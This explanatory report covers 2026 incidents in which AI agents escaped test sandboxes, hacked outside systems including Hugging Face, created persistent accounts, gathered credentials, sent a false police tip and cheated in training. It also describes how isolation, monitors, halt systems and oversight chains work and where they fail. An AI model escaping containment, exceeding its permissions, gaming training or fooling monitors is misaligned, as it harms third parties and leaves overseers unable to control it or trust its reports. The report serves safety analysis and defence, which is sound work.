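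The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. The earliest of the other incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found them. The two affected companies that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything either. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of incident on 9 October. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip claimed that the writer had seen somebody matching the description, although the page contained none. Claude's instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting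 anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

The tip did little damage because the police system marked it as spam. But Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not find it until 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also described Claude models exploiting flaws in outside servers and getting around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

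### Government websites and OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity found more cases. On 25 September, it disclosed that agents had used Census Bureau data and two websites of the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, in unexpected ways. It found that the agents had read only public information and had changed nothing at the regulator.

*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) also reports findings by Transluce, an independent research laboratory. Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude and unsuccessful hack of a Department of Education website. It also found activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and of five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Earlier in September, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than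 known* (2026) had reported that OpenAI's agents used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate without permission, though this did not amount to hacking.

OpenAI twice paused part of its development over these risks. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and announced the pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used the time to strengthen and attack-test its research environments, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold.

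The second pause was broader, covering training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted from 20 September to 1 October and followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. But Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, places the pause after the disclosure about government websites, which would mean it began at least five days later. If OpenAI's dates are right, a model breached containment again about a month after the company announced tighter security.

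On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

### Whether the tests, the security or the training failed

Anthropic at first blamed the test environments. In July it called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told Claude there was no internet access but had left a connection open. Faults in the environments do explain much of what happened. Anthropic still believes that none of the four cybersecurity incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Nobody had told the models which systems were out of bounds, and in one exercise the fictional company had the same name as a real one. OpenAI's test also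 had faults, including the apparently impossible tasks and a single credential that many agents shared.

Misconfiguration explains the other cases less well. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents got out by exploiting unknown flaws in the package server. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions over an internet connection the testers had deliberately given it. The false police tip also came from a model that was meant to be online.

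Anthropic has since withdrawn its first reading, saying in a later assessment that it relied too much on what Claude claimed to believe. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model was biased towards whatever let it continue, and reckless about harm.

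#### Ordinary security

Another explanation is that the agents had become too capable for ordinary security to contain. OpenAI's agents chained together several previously unknown flaws. After responders fixed the package server, the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. They were also harder to contain because there were many of them, and one agent could use what another had found. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

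Yet some ordinary precautions were missing. OpenAI's agents could all write to a server that the company kept connected to the internet because some work needed software packages, a familiar trade-off between isolation and usefulness. Claude got into companies' systems through weak passwords and unprotected pages, which ordinary security is supposed to prevent. The evidence of superior hacking skill is therefore strong for the Hugging Face incident but weak for Anthropic's.

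#### Training

A faulty test or a weak sandbox gives an agent the chance to misbehave, and training can make the agent more likely to take it. OpenAI found that cheating, probing the surroundings and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all increased during training runs that contributed to the research model. One agent that had to recreate a program broke into where the original was stored and copied it. The training process gave it a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

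*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a direct test of the effect of such rewards, in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarded cheating can produce such behaviour, although Anthropic's ordinary training contains a much smaller share of these environments. When the company checked its production training in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for various faults.

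The link to Anthropic's own incidents is looser. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and the bias did not increase during the training runs the company examined. In an experiment, adding more alignment training reduced the bias. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still often enough that they need containment.

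Instructions also made a large difference. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. So training had produced agents that would attack whatever they could reach when a task was very hard and nobody had spelled out the limits, but not in all conditions.

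Of the three explanations, training best accounts for why the models in all the incidents kept pursuing a task after signs that they should stop. Security and test design better explain how much damage followed. The Hugging Face break-in happened only because all three failed and staff who saw the warnings let the tests continue. Fixing any one of these failures might have prevented it, but fixing only one may not prevent the next incident, which could depend on a different combination.

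### How far this was from losing control

The Hugging Face incident was a loss of control by Uuk and colleagues' definition, because for a time OpenAI could not reliably predict or steer its agents. It fell well short of the stricter definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because people could still regain control. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and shut down nearly all work with the research model within days. Staff found and stopped one more version on 29 July. Both later pauses also show that the company could still halt its training when it chose to.

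The incidents also don't show a system seeking lasting independence. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to copy itself elsewhere, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond its assigned task. OpenAI's agents came closer. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group, and they created accounts that gave them continuing access to OpenAI's systems. But they did this as part of trying to pass a test. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents wanted to keep running after it, and some ended their own runs early to help the others.

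The motive would matter less if the agents had been more capable or the target more dangerous. An agent pursuing only a high score can still do severe harm, and it could try to keep people from interfering in order to get that score. The evidence about motives also comes largely from the models' written reasoning, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 shows that such reasoning can mislead. It would have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

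The incidents are also a poor guide to how often agents misbehave. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. These runs were hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. But Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and the searches could have missed others. The problem extends beyond two companies. Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

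## What a developer would need to have in place

Most of the 2026 incidents happened because several things went wrong together, so a developer needs several safeguards and has to test each one separately. It also needs them early, because risks now arise while a model is still in development, as the UK's AI Security Institute argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute also argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk.

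OpenAI described its current safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the model trains and takes tests in isolation. In internal deployment, OpenAI's staff use it for real work, and in external deployment, customers do. Before a model moves to the next stage, a review has to approve both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it thinks it can't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once a model leaves isolation, the company relies more on alignment.

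### Isolation

Isolation stops an agent from reaching outside systems even if it tries. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this arrangement an offline world. It has three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the agent may do, a virtual machine that separates the agent's work from the computer underneath, and a boundary around the whole cluster that blocks the internet. In July, agents had got out through a single package server. OpenAI says it has since designed its network so that a break-in to one agent's workload or one supporting service does not open a way to the internet.

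A developer can test a sandbox's isolation by having skilled attackers try to get out of it. They first agree on what counts as success, such as sending a particular string of characters to a computer outside. OpenAI continually has groups of its strongest models attempt this. The test is demanding, but a model in training may become a better hacker than the models that tested its sandbox, so the developer has to repeat the test as the model improves.

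In August, OpenAI said that the isolation work had also brought great cost and delays to its research, and that many jobs involving Astra, its next major model, had to wait until it could move them to the new environment.

### Least permissions

Even a perfect sandbox doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm with access it was given. Bhushan describes British government tests in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. There was also a campaign to persuade a project maintainer to approve a contribution. Bhushan's explanation is that the agents could do more than anyone had meant to authorise.

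A developer would need to give each agent only the permissions its task requires. The developer can test this by removing one permission at a time and seeing whether the agent can still do the task. If it can, the permission was unnecessary. For each permission that remains, somebody should work out the worst thing the agent could do with it.

OpenAI has removed shared services that might be vulnerable from its research environment and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time. But a model gets much more access when it moves to internal deployment, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Staff who use Codex, the company's coding agent, must normally use Auto-Review, which looks for risky actions and refers them to the user for approval. This helps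 if the user reads the requests carefully, but someone who sees dozens a day may start approving them out of habit.

### Protecting the weights

A developer can stop only the copies of a model that it runs itself. If a thief takes the weights, or an agent copies its own weights to a computer elsewhere, the developer's monitors and off switch no longer work on that copy. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and an attempt to steal weights might well begin with that kind of access.

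The size of the weights gives the defender some time. If they fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, a thief with a connection of a billion bits per second needs about 2 hours and 13 minutes to copy them. A developer can lengthen this by capping the rate at which data may leave the cluster. To make sure that a thief can't finish before anyone notices, the cap has to be below

size of the weights ÷ time to detect the theft.

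If detection takes eight days, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in, the cap has to be below about 12 million bits per second. If detection takes an hour, the cap can be as high as about 2.2 billion. Faster detection lets the developer leave much more room for legitimate traffic.

The cap on outgoing data has to cover every route, including an employee carrying out a disk. A thief might also get under the cap by compressing the weights or stealing a smaller model. To test the protection, a developer could plant a worthless file as large as the weights, ask a team to steal it with and without inside help, and measure how much gets out before anyone reacts.

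OpenAI's offline training closes the most obvious route for copying a model's weights out during research. The route partly reopens in internal deployment, where the company watches especially for attempts to send data out. A model can also be copied without access to its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. After releasing a model, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for customers who do this, and combines evidence from several accounts.

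### Detection

A developer needs monitoring because barriers sometimes fail, and it can't respond to a failure it doesn't notice. OpenAI now monitors in several stages, starting with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The company estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

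The stages are useful because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On the 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic first found six bad ones, it would have raised about 5 correct alerts and 1,410 false ones. Only about one alert in 260 would have been real, and staff might well have dismissed it after investigating hundreds of false alarms. A second, more careful check can remove most of the false alarms before they reach a person.

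To test a monitor, a developer can plant misbehaviour and record how much of it the monitor catches, how quickly, and how many false alarms it raises. OpenAI also tests how easy its models are to monitor. A model that writes its intention to cheat in its chain of thought is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it.

Verma, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. There is considerable evidence for this. OpenAI took 54 days to discover what its agents were doing with their internet access. Anthropic overlooked one incident for about seven months, and its first search of its records also missed it.

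By contrast, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*), a large improvement on 54 days.

But it was also an easy case, because an agent in a sealed cluster has no legitimate reason to be online, so any outside connection can set off an alarm. Once an agent is allowed online, the monitor has to determine whether a particular message or form is wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted its false police tip through an ordinary web form, and Anthropic took 72 days to find it. Verma's argument is therefore strongest for agents that do real work outside isolation.

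Detection is also harder to verify than isolation. A developer can compare a network's settings with a written rule, but it can't count the incidents its monitors missed. Testers can plant misbehaviour to see whether the monitors catch it, but this is only a partial check because they can plant only what they have thought of.

### A halt that works in time

The September incident exposed a different weakness. A staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. It continued for roughly another two and a half hours, until staff shut it down.

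OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that the company has since introduced. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), explains how it works. When a monitor finds a problem, it can send the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps a temporary record of recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

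Two features make the system more dependable. It runs in the shared infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a program. It also refuses all requests if Control Room breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, so an agent would gain nothing by attacking it in these ways. OpenAI now uses Control Room for all research with its most advanced models and is extending it to other research.

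The halt stops the model, but ordinary programs that the model has already started on other machines may keep running. Stan also reports that experts doubt off switches in general, because large models run in data centres around the world and a company may not control all of them. A realistic drill should therefore check that everything the model started has also stopped, and should include a test with Control Room out of action.

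#### Why detection time matters more

The time an agent has to do harm is

detection time + decision time + halt time.

In the Hugging Face break-in, detection took eight days. A 35-second halt would have added about 0.005% to that time. Detecting the agents 1% sooner would have saved nearly two hours, far more than making the halt instantaneous.

In September, by contrast, detection took 12 minutes and the decision and halt took 150, so about 93% of the time passed after the alert. If staff had ordered a 35-second halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would have had less than 16 minutes instead of 2 hours and 42 minutes. A fast halt is therefore well worth having, but once a developer has one, detection and decision take up nearly all the remaining time.

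OpenAI's own targets lead to the same conclusion. In August it said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a problem. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. Adding a 35-second halt brings the total to just over an hour, and the halt is less than 1% of that. The first 30 minutes start only when the monitoring system detects a problem, so the targets don't limit how long an agent could misbehave before then.

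Many agents working at once can do a lot even in an hour. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. That many agents do about 97 hours of combined work in 35 seconds, and more than a year's work in an hour. The developer has to rely on isolation and permissions to prevent any harm that agents could do before a halt takes effect.

### People with authority to use the halt

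If the system doesn't halt automatically, someone still has to order it to. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw the warning and advised that nobody needed to stop the test, so a faster off switch wouldn't have helped.

Under the rule OpenAI announced in August, the system pages the safety, security and research teams if the monitors find that an agent has probably crossed an important security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, OpenAI seems to have treated uncertainty as a reason to continue.

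An unannounced drill at three in the morning would show whether the people on call are able and willing to act on such a rule. The developer should check whether they stopped the run without first asking a senior manager, and how long they took. It can also count how many real halts turned out to be unnecessary. If none were, the staff are probably waiting until they are certain before they halt a run.

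Deciding whether a model may move to wider use is slower and involves more senior people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The leaders are also responsible for releasing products, so the arrangement depends heavily on the board's willingness to overrule them. The emergency halt should not have to go through this process.

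### Recovery

After a halt, the developer has to remove whatever access the agents gained and close the route they used. OpenAI's July repairs to its package server held for only about a day once the tests resumed. A repair is finished only when attackers have tried and failed to use the old route and others like it. The developer also has to replace every password and key the agents might have seen, and delete any accounts they created.

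OpenAI did more during its pause after the September incident. It looked for the cause, blocked the route at two independent layers, and said it would not resume training the model involved. Abandoning a model can be necessary for recovery because restoring the servers does not undo what the model has learned. If training rewarded an agent for breaking out, the tendency to do so is in its weights, and the developer may have to return to an earlier version or start again.

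OpenAI says it investigates every safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses failures where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group resolves disagreements. This should help other developers learn from near misses, although OpenAI still decides which ones to disclose.

A developer can test recovery by restoring part of its systems from backups and timing how long it takes to return to a state it trusts. Some harm cannot be undone, such as a leak of private data, which is another reason to put more effort into prevention and detection.

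### Safety cases

A developer with all these safeguards still has to decide whether they are good enough. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly defines safety cases as arguments about deployment in a given context. Context matters because a good case for training a model in a sealed cluster does not show that staff can safely use the same model with internet access.

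Suppose a laboratory wants to continue a training run for another month. Its safety case might start with the claim that the model will do no serious harm outside the cluster during that time. The authors then divide this into smaller claims that would together make it true:

- The agents can't get out of the cluster by any route the laboratory knows of.
- If one gets out anyway, staff will detect it within an hour and stop it within another minute.
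- An agent can't do serious harm outside in an hour and a minute.

Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of attempted escapes, planted misbehaviour and timed drills. The case should also list its assumptions and the developments that would invalidate it, such as a sudden improvement in the model's hacking ability. A reviewer can then challenge each step separately, which is much easier than judging a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously.

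OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. But it treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

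#### Where the evidence is weakest

Failed escape attempts in testing are weaker evidence of containment than they seem. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the chance of success is below about 1% per attempt (since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 5%). If 10,000 agents then made one attempt each, as many as 100 escapes would be consistent with the test results. This calculation also assumes the agents would try the same kinds of attack as the testers, with the same skill.

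Claims about combined safeguards are also easy to exaggerate. If three barriers each fail 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if there is also a 0.1% chance that something defeats all three at once, such as a stolen administrator password, the overall risk rises to about one in a thousand. The developer therefore has to show in its safety case that the safeguards don't share a weakness. That may become harder if AI models do most security work, including defending against other models, as OpenAI expects them to soon. If the same model designs the sandbox, tests it and monitors the agents inside, one blind spot could affect all three tasks.

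A safety case also has to state which definition of catastrophic risk its main claim uses, because definitions can differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the European Union's AI Act, notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A risk might therefore count as catastrophic under one framework but not the other.

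The developer writes the safety case for its own model and has a strong commercial interest in the conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments help build a field of independent reviewers and encourage companies to share their safety cases. An outside reviewer is more likely than the developer to look for escape routes missing from the case.

### How far walls can replace good dispositions

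Many AI safety researchers saw the summer's incidents mainly as a crisis for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between them and the cybersecurity community. There is a practical reason to want one. The chance of harm from an agent that tries to get past its limits is

chance that it tries × chance that the limits fail if it does.

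Better training reduces the first number and better isolation reduces the second, so a developer can use one to make up for weakness in the other. But this works only when the limits block the harmful action. If an agent has permission to edit a company's source code, network settings won't stop it from making harmful edits. Much of the safety in internal deployment therefore has to come from the agent's disposition.

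#### Training Claude to give reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated what kind of training improves a model's disposition. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, older models that they could be sure had not read about the tests in their original training data. The tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. These are the approximate average results for Claude Sonnet 4:

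| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% |

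The first set of training examples made little difference, although every example showed the right behaviour. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. Training on advice to users was by far the most efficient, although it looked least like the test because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full method, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

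In another experiment, training on stories of AIs behaving well and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such gains also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging because OpenAI's agents became more inclined to cheat during that stage.

The experiments also show how a developer could mislead itself by relying on the blackmail test in a safety case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on dilemmas like those in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

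#### Whether the improvement carries over

The advice training improved results on a separate automated audit as well as on the dilemmas. But the audit was still a test, and real work produces situations that nobody planned. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic's methods have substantially improved its models since Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real. It seems that a model can learn to refuse to blackmail an engineer without learning to give up on a hacking task.

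A developer therefore shouldn't assume that good behaviour in one setting will continue in the next. This matters when a model moves from research to internal deployment, because it gains access to real systems and the company starts to rely more on its disposition. Before that move, OpenAI tests models for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of real Codex work to see how the models would behave. Replays are a better guide to everyday conduct than fictional dilemmas, but they contain only the kinds of work that earlier models did. A more cautious developer could let staff use a new model with access to one system at first, and add each further system only after the monitors had watched the model do real work in the previous one.

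## Whether capability can be raised step by step without losing control

A developer that gives a new model access to one system at a time could also raise capability in steps, moving to a more capable model only after showing that it can control the current one. This approach is appealing because nobody would need to know today how to control a superintelligence. At each step, people would only need to control a model slightly more capable than the last, and they could use the previous model to help.

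### The argument by induction

The reasoning resembles mathematical induction. To prove that a statement holds for every whole number, a mathematician shows that it holds for 1, and that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. The ratchet needs four premises:

1. People control the first system.
2. Using a system they control, people can build a somewhat more capable one and check whether they control that one too.
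3. A system passes the check only if people control it.
4. If a system fails the check, people stop. They don't use it or build on it until they have fixed the fault.

If all four are true, people control every system they go on to use. Safety depends mainly on an accurate check and people's willingness to stop. If nobody can devise a check for the next model, even with the current model's help, development stalls but people keep control. So the argument doesn't show that anyone can reach superintelligence safely.

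The argument also has a gap. Nobody can check a new system until it exists, so during the check the sandbox has to hold a system more capable than any it has held before.

#### How the premises could be false

Raising capability step by step without losing control requires a developer to have control at the start, and that is already in doubt. For a time in July 2026, OpenAI could not reliably steer its own agents.

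The capability gap between a new model and its overseer may also widen at each step. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If each model speeds up that research, each step may be larger than the one before. A check that worked when the new model was slightly more capable than its overseer may fail when the gap is large.

If a developer uses one model to write the training data, tests and monitoring software for the next, a hidden fault in the first can spread to the next through any of these. Small faults can also add up across models even if each one passes its checks. If a check allows each new model to be 2% less reliable at obeying stop orders than its predecessor, reliability could fall by a third after twenty models (0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67). A developer can avoid this by holding each model to a fixed standard instead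 of comparing it with the last one.

The check may be unable to distinguish good behaviour from the appearance of it, because a model that recognises a test can behave well only during the test. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Probes of the model's internal activity found signs in 29% of transcripts that it recognised a test, but it said so in only about 1%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, misbehaviour rose modestly.

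Finally, people may not stop after a warning. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the warning of 27 June, even though they would have lost very little by halting it. Halting a company's most valuable project because of an ambiguous result would be much harder.

### The arithmetic of repeated steps

No real check is perfect, so each step carries some risk of losing control. If the chance of keeping control is 99% at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of keeping it through 20 steps is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. At 95% per step, it falls to about 36%. To have a 90% chance of keeping control through all 20 steps, a developer needs about a 99.5% chance at each step.

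Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express the same idea as a half-life, the time after which the chance of still having control has fallen to one half. If a step fails with probability p and there is one step every τ months, the half-life is

τ × log(½) / log(1 − p).

With p = 0.05, this comes to 13.5 steps, which would take nearly seven years at two steps a year but just over one year at one step a month.

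The risks at each step are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the whole method of checking is unsound. If it is unsound, control fails at the first step; otherwise, the method always works. The chance of keeping control through 20 steps is then 95%, compared with 36% if each step carried an independent 5% risk, and success at the first step is excellent evidence about the rest. But the risk may grow with capability. If it is 1% at the first step, 2% at the second and so on up to 20%, the chance of keeping control through all 20 steps is only about 10%. The chance of keeping it through the first five is 86%, so a developer could easily mistake a good early record for proof that the method works.

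Developers can greatly reduce the risk by repairing faults before the harm becomes permanent. If a fault appears in 5% of steps and developers find and fix four out of five in time, only 1% of steps end in a lasting loss of control. The chance of getting through 20 steps without such a loss is then 82%, compared with 36% if no faults are repaired. This works only while people can still find the faults and the system still lets them make corrections.

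### How well weaker systems oversee stronger ones

These probabilities are only examples. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate real ones for scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which one model, the Guard, tries to catch or resist another, Houdini. The games are Mafia (finding a hidden enemy in a group), Debate (judging which of two debaters is right), Backdoor Code (finding a deliberate flaw in a program) and Wargames (preventing an AI's escape in a simulated story).

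Each model received a rating in each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In their theory, a small increase in general ability doesn't help a model that is too weak to play. Above some threshold, its rating in the game rises linearly with general ability, then levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows.

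The slopes of these lines differed between games. In Mafia, the Guard gained more from general ability than Houdini did. In Debate and Wargames, the Guard's rating rose while Houdini's hardly changed. Backdoor Code was less encouraging because Houdini gained more from added ability, although the Guard started with an advantage. Better models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to detect.

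#### Whether smaller steps help

Engels and colleagues also calculated the chance of success for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and a point of general ability adds a point to a model's rating in either role. Suppose also that the Guard has an advantage of 400 points over an equally able Houdini, so that it wins ten times out of eleven. The number of steps then has the following effect:

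| Number of steps | Guard's rating compared with Houdini's | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points behind | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | Equal | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points ahead | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 points ahead | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 360 points ahead | 89% | 9% |

Smaller steps are individually safer, but more of them are needed, and in this example four is the best number. If the Guard had no advantage over an equally able opponent, a single step would be best, because dividing it would only add chances to fail. So besides small steps, the controllable ratchet needs an overseer with an advantage over a system of its own level, such as access to that system's internal activity or the power to restrict what it can do.

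Engels and colleagues estimate that when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer, the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. All the rates fall as the gap grows. A summary on a discussion forum, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts success near zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

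These rates are a poor estimate of the risk at a real laboratory. The models listed in the summary have general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so a gap of 400 points is wider than the range the experiments covered. They are also much weaker than today's models, and they misbehaved because the researchers told them to. Engels and colleagues note that errors at one step could make errors at the next more or less likely, which multiplying the rates together does not account for. However, an earlier finding cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025) also suggests that oversight has a limit, since weak language models could judge stronger ones in some conditions but not when the gap became too large. There is even less evidence on agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes formal safety guarantees and methods for many-step tasks as relatively underexplored.

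### When faults spread and developers repair them

One failure in a chain ends control. EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, published a model of AI governability in 2026 that instead treats control as a matter of degree. The model divides the work AI does to build future AI into two pools. Cooperative work tends to produce successors that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative work tends to produce successors that are harder to oversee and that go on to produce more like themselves. The outcome depends on which pool comes to dominate as AI takes over more of the research.

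Cooperative systems sometimes produce uncooperative ones by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Developers find some of the misbehaviour and fix some of what they find. The fraction they detect is

m / (m + e),

where m stands for the accumulated means of detection, such as monitors and audits, and e for everything that makes misbehaviour hard to see. Uncooperative systems add to e by evading monitors, but e also grows simply because AI systems take on larger and more complicated work.

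For a rough calculation, suppose 5 units of work in 100 are uncooperative, both pools reproduce themselves equally well, and leakage is 6%. Before any repair, the next generation contains 5 + 0.06 × 95 = 10.7 uncooperative units. If developers fix a quarter of the misbehaviour, about 8 remain, and the uncooperative share rises from 5% to 8%. To keep it at 5%, they would need to fix more than half of all misbehaviour, including what they haven't noticed.

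In EleutherAI's full model, the uncooperative share also starts at 5%, and developers detect half of the misbehaviour. On the central estimates, the share eventually settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk. Any one of these changes would keep the share below that line:

| What the model includes | Central estimate | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI work | About 6% | Half as much |
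| Growth of uncooperative work | Same as cooperative work | About 30% slower |
| Monitoring effort | Present level | About 3 times as much |
| Speed of fixing known faults | Present level | About 6 times as fast |

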